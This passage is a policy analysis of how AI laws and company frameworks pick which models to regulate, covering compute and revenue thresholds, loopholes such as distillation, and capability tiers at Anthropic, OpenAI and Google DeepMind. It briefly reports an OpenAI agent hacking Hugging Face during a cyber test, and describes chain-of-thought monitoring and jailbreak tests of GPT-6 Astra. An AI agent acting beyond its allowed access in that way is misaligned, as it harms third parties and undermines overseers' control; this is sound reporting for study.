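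The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. The sum is trivial for a developer that can afford 10^26 operations. The safety duties apply regardless of revenue. Korea instead uses company size to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

### Why the states added a revenue test

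California's legislature wanted to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The committee's analysis bases the two tiers on resources, so developers with more money take on more work and the rest keep basic duties to publish and report. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold between the tiers at $100 million. In response to opposition, the bill's author raised it to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York originally defined large developers by their compute but switched to revenue when it amended the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

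A revenue test is practical because companies already calculate revenue, accountants already check it, and nobody has to inspect a model. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so a start-up could pay for a frontier run with investors' money before it had sold anything. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that releases its first product in January 2027 and earns $2 billion by December does not become a large developer until 2028.

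In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a more ambitious case for looking at the developer. They argue that the law should regulate frontier companies as organisations and identify them by something like their total spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks that concern them are not tied to any single model. A company can have poor security, let staff use an unreleased model carelessly, or hand much of its research to AI agents, and a rule attached to one training run may not cover any of this. Bank supervision is a precedent, since regulators examine a bank's capital and controls without approving every loan.

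The obvious objection is that a small or new company can train a dangerous model. Newsom made this point about SB 1047. Critics of that bill also feared that its fixed threshold would miss smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

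How serious this is depends on how quickly dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. As long as they appear first at a few very rich companies, a rule about those companies will catch them early and cover conduct that a rule about models would miss. Once a company can reproduce them for a few million dollars, company size is no longer a useful filter. A training compute threshold then fails too, because the cheaper model will probably fall below any threshold set for frontier models.

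Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the developer's size in place of a compute threshold. The states have not really tried this, because their laws reserve the heavier duties for large developers with a model above 10^26. A giant company whose models all stay below 10^26 has no duties under these laws, and a start-up above 10^26 has only the light ones. Covering developers that met either condition would have closed both gaps, but it would also have regulated many large companies whose models pose little danger.

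### What California's experts advised

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025. It compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the relevant quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. Its experts concluded that no single threshold suits every purpose. They considered compute the most attractive cost-based measure, but thought it worked best combined with other measures. They saw promise in thresholds based on risk evaluations or on a model's effects after release, despite practical problems. They were sceptical of generic thresholds based on developer size, so SB 53's revenue test came more from the legislature than from them.

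They also pointed to the EU's Annex XIII as a way to keep several criteria available, and advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating its value. LawAI, a legal think tank, had argued in its comments on the draft that a threshold can become too broad, too narrow or both at once, and that a mechanism for updating it is likely to be dropped from the final bill unless it has determined supporters.

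Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, considering how early, simply and verifiably a developer's status can be determined. The department can recommend a different compute figure or criteria based on capability, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

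## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1: how well size and compute predict capability

Every compute threshold is based on the assumption that training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Three models from 2025 are a good test of this. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best model in mathematics after a fairly small training run. In February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which probably took more compute to train than any of its earlier models. Six months later it released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks and very likely took less compute. Legislators could have used parameter counts instead, but those are an even worse guide.

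### Why parameter counts mislead

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, has 180 billion, so a rule based on parameter count would treat them alike. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and the institute trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took about twelve times as much compute (3.8 × 10^24 FLOP against 3.2 × 10^23).

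Mixture-of-experts models cause a different problem because their size can be measured by total parameters or by the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion for each token. DeepSeek's model is about four times as large as Meta's by total parameters but about an eighth as large by active parameters.

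Counting only active parameters doesn't improve the prediction much. V4.1-Flash, a newer DeepSeek model, uses at most 16 billion active parameters, a third as many as V4-Pro. DeepSeek compared the two models before post-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that they scored similarly on knowledge and comprehension, and that V4.1-Flash came close to or beat V4-Pro on several reasoning and coding benchmarks.

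Small models can also learn from the output of larger ones. DeepSeek had R1 write worked answers and used them to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the small model solved 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released two months earlier and more than four times as large, solved 50%.

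### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so outsiders have to estimate it. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that works out to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

A list of large models that Epoch AI published in 2025 has a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10^25. There the group worked backwards from benchmark scores to the compute that a model with such scores would normally take. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the answer was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so error may explain part of the gap. The rest would mean that GPT-4.5 performed like a model with a much smaller training run. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, as he told Transformer's *Where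 have the really big AI models gone?*

Each GPT model used more training compute than the last until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning models then introduced a new kind of post-training, in which a model learns through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch estimates that this method achieves the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and still spend $2 million on post-training.

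OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, training data and time than the company had while Anthropic was ahead in coding. The compute saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The EU's rules for counting compute exclude most experiments.

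Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-5's training used, so the public cannot tell whether it is above the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. A commenter on the forum post *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* describes a hypothetical version with 250 billion active parameters and 300 trillion training tokens. Pre-training alone would then take 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though the commenter calls that many tokens unlikely.

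GPT-5 is an extreme case of a wider trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected the trend to end soon, and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training would soon be too large a share of total training compute to keep growing so fast on its own.

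### What DeepSeek-R1 cost to train

DeepSeek has published much more than OpenAI. R1 began as DeepSeek-V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters that the company trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The V3 report, which *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes, puts full training at 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, this matches the estimate from parameters and tokens if utilization was 33%, which is well within the normal range.

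Turning V3 into a reasoning model took far less chip time than training V3. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 198 hours on 512 chips for an experimental version called R1-Zero, about 80 hours on the same chips for R1, and 5,000 chip-hours to prepare training examples. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 took, well below the 20% share that Erben and colleagues estimated for R1's post-training. The share of FLOP is probably lower still, because chips spend more time waiting when a model is generating answers than when it is being trained on them.

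This small addition greatly changed the model. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. R1 reached 79.8%. OpenAI reported 36.7% for GPT-4.5, which used somewhere between 35 and 160 times as much training compute as R1.

The order reverses on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where GPT-4.5 scores 62.5% and R1 scores 30.1%. A large pre-training run still gives a model knowledge that reinforcement learning does not. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends on whether the danger lies in knowing obscure facts or in working through a long problem, and a single compute total cannot distinguish these two abilities.

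R1's total of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than 4% of the American threshold.

Other developers quickly put more compute into the same methods. Epoch AI and its co-authors found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, a developer that starts with reinforcement learning at 1% of pre-training compute needs two tenfold increases, or six to ten months, to use equal amounts for both.

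### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from the data. For example, DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and scores higher on most standard benchmarks, yet it took about a sixth of the compute, a reduction of roughly threefold a year.

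Published estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a given capability vary with what they include. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a reduction of about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three broader estimates, in which the requirement halves every six to eight months or falls three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) also counts post-training. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and gets 16- to 60-fold a year.

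These figures are all uncertain, because few developers disclose their compute, which leaves some trend lines based on only a handful of models, and because companies tune their models to the benchmarks researchers use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds reductions from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and calls its method "quite unreliable". Still, nearly all the estimates are at or above twofold, so an annual halving is a cautious assumption.

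Under that assumption, an ability that requires C FLOP when a law passes will require C / 2^t FLOP t years later. The table applies this formula to the EU's threshold and adds two faster rates.

| Years since the threshold was set | Requirement halves each year | Falls to a third each year | Falls to a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
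| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 10^20 |

Even if the compute needed only halves each year, after five years a developer could match a model that was once exactly at the threshold with less compute than Thomson Reuters used to customise Qwen. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would need to fall to 10^25 after 3.3 years to keep covering the same abilities. At the tenfold rate in the last column, a single A100 chip could train the model in four days by the fifth year. That rate may describe the past few years, but it is hard to believe it can continue for long.

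One proposed remedy is to set the threshold in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. Heim and Koessler consider this a better indicator of risk but much harder to measure. In the table, the multiplier after two years ranges from 4 at the slowest rate to 100 at the fastest, so a regulator who picked the wrong rate could misplace the threshold by a factor of 25.

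The trend also limits how long any compute rule can work. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training runs will first fall below the threshold and later fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough for such a run, governments could no longer control dangerous training through compute.

There is some evidence that small developers gain less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. Earlier work had found a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over that period, but at small scale they could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, above all the switch from an older network design, the LSTM,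 to the transformer that current language models use. A modern transformer is about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

If later inventions behave the same way, the biggest training runs benefit most, which is a reason to keep monitoring them. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the authors extrapolated their results by five orders of magnitude. They also did not measure gains from data or post-training, where DeepSeek found its savings.

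### More computation for each answer

A model's ability also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, writes long chains of reasoning before it replies. Epoch AI and its co-authors think OpenAI built it from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its highest setting. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Some of the gain comes from the extra training and some from the longer answers.

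Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off in most fields, but it continues in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answers. In those fields, 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These figures are rough because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this trade-off.

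Cost limits the practice, because the developer pays for the extra computation on every request. A company with millions of users can't afford a thousandfold increase for all of them. But a group planning one cyberattack might need only a few very good answers, and could afford them.

Tools have a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a model to files, databases and other software, which makes it much better at programming without further training. No training-compute threshold accounts for this improvement.

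### The case for measuring ability directly

Testing the finished system captures all these effects, whether an ability came from pre-training, training on a larger model's answers, reinforcement learning or good tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI as models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Algorithmic progress cannot make that definition obsolete, because the standard rises with the leading models.

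But under a relative standard, a model could drop out of the definition after a year because rivals had overtaken it, even if it could still help someone build a weapon. A fixed standard avoids this. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered any model that would probably perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It would therefore still have covered a model that reached the same ability with less compute. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

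The main objection to both versions is the burden of testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, argued that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin start-ups, and that most of the models tested would obviously pose no risk. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 variants of Llama. Ordinary benchmarks could cheaply reduce the number of models that need this testing, but only after training, and test results are uncertain.

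### Compute as a first filter

A few earlier papers had suggested compute thresholds. In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended them in detail, mainly as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. They argue that developers know training compute before a run starts, can calculate it with little effort, and can't easily reduce it without weakening the model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler, who were partly responding to Hooker, argued that she had overlooked the limited purpose of thresholds.

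The claim that developers can't easily cut compute has held up worst. Heim and Koessler limited this claim to a given architecture and training algorithm, and they expected the link between compute and risk to shift gradually. Instead, reasoning training reduced the need for pre-training about tenfold within a year or so. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute because it had found a cheaper way to build a better product, not because it was trying to avoid a law, and every competitor has the same incentive.

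Advance notice has also become less useful. A large pre-training run still takes months of planning, but the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero and R1 lasted 278 hours (less than twelve days), which is shorter than the two weeks the EU gives a provider to send its notice. An authority that learns about a pre-training run in advance may know little about the abilities that a short second stage will add.

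Compute remains easy to count for a developer that keeps good records, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't necessarily track the exact figure. Counting it is much harder for outsiders. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP, but it could not rule out that they were above it.

How well the filter works depends on its level. The next table gives Epoch's estimates for several important models, along with the R1 and GPT-4.5 figures calculated above.

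| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the 10^26 used in US states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| o1 (preview) | September 2024 | GPT-4o's figure plus 1% to 30% | Probably | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
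| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.5 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Unclear |

Strong reasoning first appeared in o1, which was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. R1 followed four months later and used less than that. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would therefore have alerted an authority to the new ability when it first appeared, but would have missed the cheaper version that anyone could download. The American threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed both. In this case, only the EU's threshold works as the kind of filter Heim and Koessler describe.

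The American threshold should work better now that the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI and its co-authors criticize how governments count compute, but they also expect new abilities to keep appearing first among the developers that spend the most on it. If they are right, a threshold can still give early warning of new abilities, but it can't stop them from spreading, because other developers may reproduce them within months using a fraction of the compute.

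The EU can designate such followers individually, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that this will be enough. He argues that the Commission implicitly relies on having only a few leading companies to watch. If cheaper methods let many more companies build frontier models, the AI Office will not have the staff to examine them all, and the presumption at 10^25 will become the cutoff in practice.

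Regulators have reason to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but also to raise it as more harmless models exceed it. Lee (2025) calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month (*Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that regulators set the threshold according to what models trained with that much compute can do in capability tests. This seems better than a fixed schedule because it does not depend on an estimate of algorithmic progress.

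### Four loopholes and their proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos studied how a developer could exploit the weak link between compute and ability. They wrote just before President Trump revoked the executive order, and later rules have closed some of the gaps they found.

Extensive fine-tuning is the simplest loophole. A developer trains a model to just below the threshold, then continues general training and calls it fine-tuning. The authors would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Under a standard scaling law, 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect. The EU and the American states now count a developer's own fine-tuning from the first operation, so the loophole remains mainly where a second company does the fine-tuning.

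Developers can also save compute by adding new, untrained parameters to a finished model instead of starting again. The paper estimates the savings at 20% to 76% and proposes lowering the threshold for such models to between a half and a fifth of its normal level. It also proposes converting any extra computation used to answer requests into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal computation per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model and exceed the EU's threshold.

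These two repairs would remove much of compute's appeal as a regulatory measure. A regulator would need a conversion factor for each technique, and the factors vary by task and method. Many of the savings from adding parameters come from models like BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. The conversion for extra computation would also make a model's legal status depend on how customers use it.

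The widest gap is the reuse of larger models, mostly through distillation, which the authors estimate can cut compute by up to a factor of ten. They propose either a threshold ten times lower for distilled models or a rule that any model distilled from one above the threshold has the same duties as the larger model, even if the developer never releases the larger model. The EU has adopted neither proposal, and its guidelines exempt the compute used to train the larger model.

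The inheritance rule is the more practical of the two because it requires no conversion factor, only a record of which models were distilled from which. It would have covered the smaller Llama 4 models, which Meta distilled from Llama 4 Behemoth, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also cover many small models that pose little danger, so developers would need a way to show that a particular model had not inherited dangerous abilities.

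## Capability tiers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies tied safeguards to measured model capabilities before any government did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each document defines capability tiers and describes the safeguards required at each tier. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice.

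### The tiers and who assigns them

The table summarizes the tiers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025).

| Tier | Cyber | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No separate tier | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Higher: help for expert teams to make new and far more destructive ones | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top research teams |
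| OpenAI, High | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Meaningful help for novices to create a known threat | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Fully automates AI research |
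| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Enough help with major attacks to cause severe additional harm | Enough help for groups with modest resources to cause severe additional harm | Substantially speeds up AI progress or, at a further level, automates any AI research team at Google |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their documents. Anthropic's reached version 3.3 in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added a second kind of tier, the Tracked Capability Level, in some fields.

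Each company must judge whether test results place a model in a given tier, because the tiers are not defined by test scores. OpenAI runs automated tests, then has experts examine the model more closely. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a tier, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert levels set below the critical tier, and internal councils review the results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's latest version, calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

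Outside reviewers play some part at all three companies, but each developer assigns its own model's tier. The staff who do this work can also change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Higher tiers require stronger safeguards. OpenAI requires protection against theft and misuse before a High model is released, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind pairs each critical level with a security standard and asks for a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's current policy relies on regular risk reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models and its safeguards against it.

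### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic originally grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the normal standard, and ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 gave the company two ways to release a model. If it could show that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, ASL-2 safeguards were enough. Otherwise it had to apply ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger. The company could therefore apply ASL-3 without first proving that the model was dangerous.

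On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. One piece of evidence was a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

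For customers, the main change was a set of classifiers, smaller models that read questions and answers as they pass and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's parameters, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the servers that held them, which would give staff more time to notice a theft.

The rule worked because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready and not too burdensome. If Anthropic was too cautious about Opus 4, it did some unnecessary engineering and wrongly blocked some questions. Without the safeguards, the same doubt would have forced the company to hold back its best model because of an inconclusive test.

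Eight days before the release, when it would have to meet the ASL-3 security requirement, Anthropic narrowed the requirement to exclude theft by some employees with access to the systems that process the parameters. Anthropic could make this change on its own because the requirement was company policy rather than law. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the change as a quiet weakening.

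### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" tier

OpenAI's framework was much less complete at the tier that GPT-6 Astra reached. The April 2025 edition required safeguards during development for a Critical model but did not specify them, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. The framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified them. The company expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical tier.

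In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during a cyber test. OpenAI's Astra model was not involved, but the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

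Many Astra workloads and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws may have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, that became public between June and August. On this version, Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert tests, it broke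 out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

These are serious abilities, but the first definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI has not defined "many". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports more mixed results. In Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class, Elite. A sceptical reviewer could have used these results to argue for a High rating.

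The safeguards cover misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model. During development, OpenAI isolates the computers that run Astra's code and encrypts saved copies of the model. It also monitors the model's internal activity and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot dismiss it within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

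For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and initially limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring because the model still fails to refuse some of these requests.

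Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt". The company stopped work that fell short of its new controls and continued smaller-scale work that met them. It then judged the safeguards sufficient under the framework. Under a stricter reading, OpenAI would have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified what a Critical model needs. OpenAI was writing the standard and judging its own compliance in the same month, so outsiders had no fixed standard to check the decision against.

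### The UK institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier range, which simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

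AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Nobody deliberately planted a way in. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

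Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but without a password for it. Its goal was to take control of the Windows systems in the research section by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the model no other guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
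| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The successful models ran experiments on the network, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen these behaviours in its earlier ranges.

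Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public product. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, a Windows feature that protects passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into outward-facing machines.

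The router error is the most serious of these because it removed a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to test. It weakens any claim about how a well-run company would fare, but it affects the comparison between models much less, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results fit the second definition of that tier particularly well, because the models were given a general goal and devised and carried out a whole attack.

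### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy contained the clearest promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with a weaker commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises a delay mainly where Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors.

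Anthropic (2026) gave two kinds of reason, measurement and competition. On measurement, its models had approached the thresholds, but testing could not establish whether they had crossed them, and a laboratory study of biological risk took so long that more capable models were available before it ended. On competition, the safeguards for the highest tiers might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and a careful company that stopped could leave the frontier to less careful ones.

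Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Time magazine that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He feared that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's two reasons support different remedies. If a threshold is hard to measure, a company can keep its promise to pause but do so at a lower capability level. Only the argument about competition justifies giving up the promise, and it also supports a rule that binds every developer.

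OpenAI has also changed its promise. Its 2023 framework ruled out further development of any model that remained Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version called for a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* reported. The conditions for doing so included a public announcement and a finding that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

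*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique from that year, asked whether the High tier for cyber was set too high and how quickly a model might go from High to Critical. The step from High to Critical took about seven months. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber in February 2026 and confirmed Astra as Critical in September.

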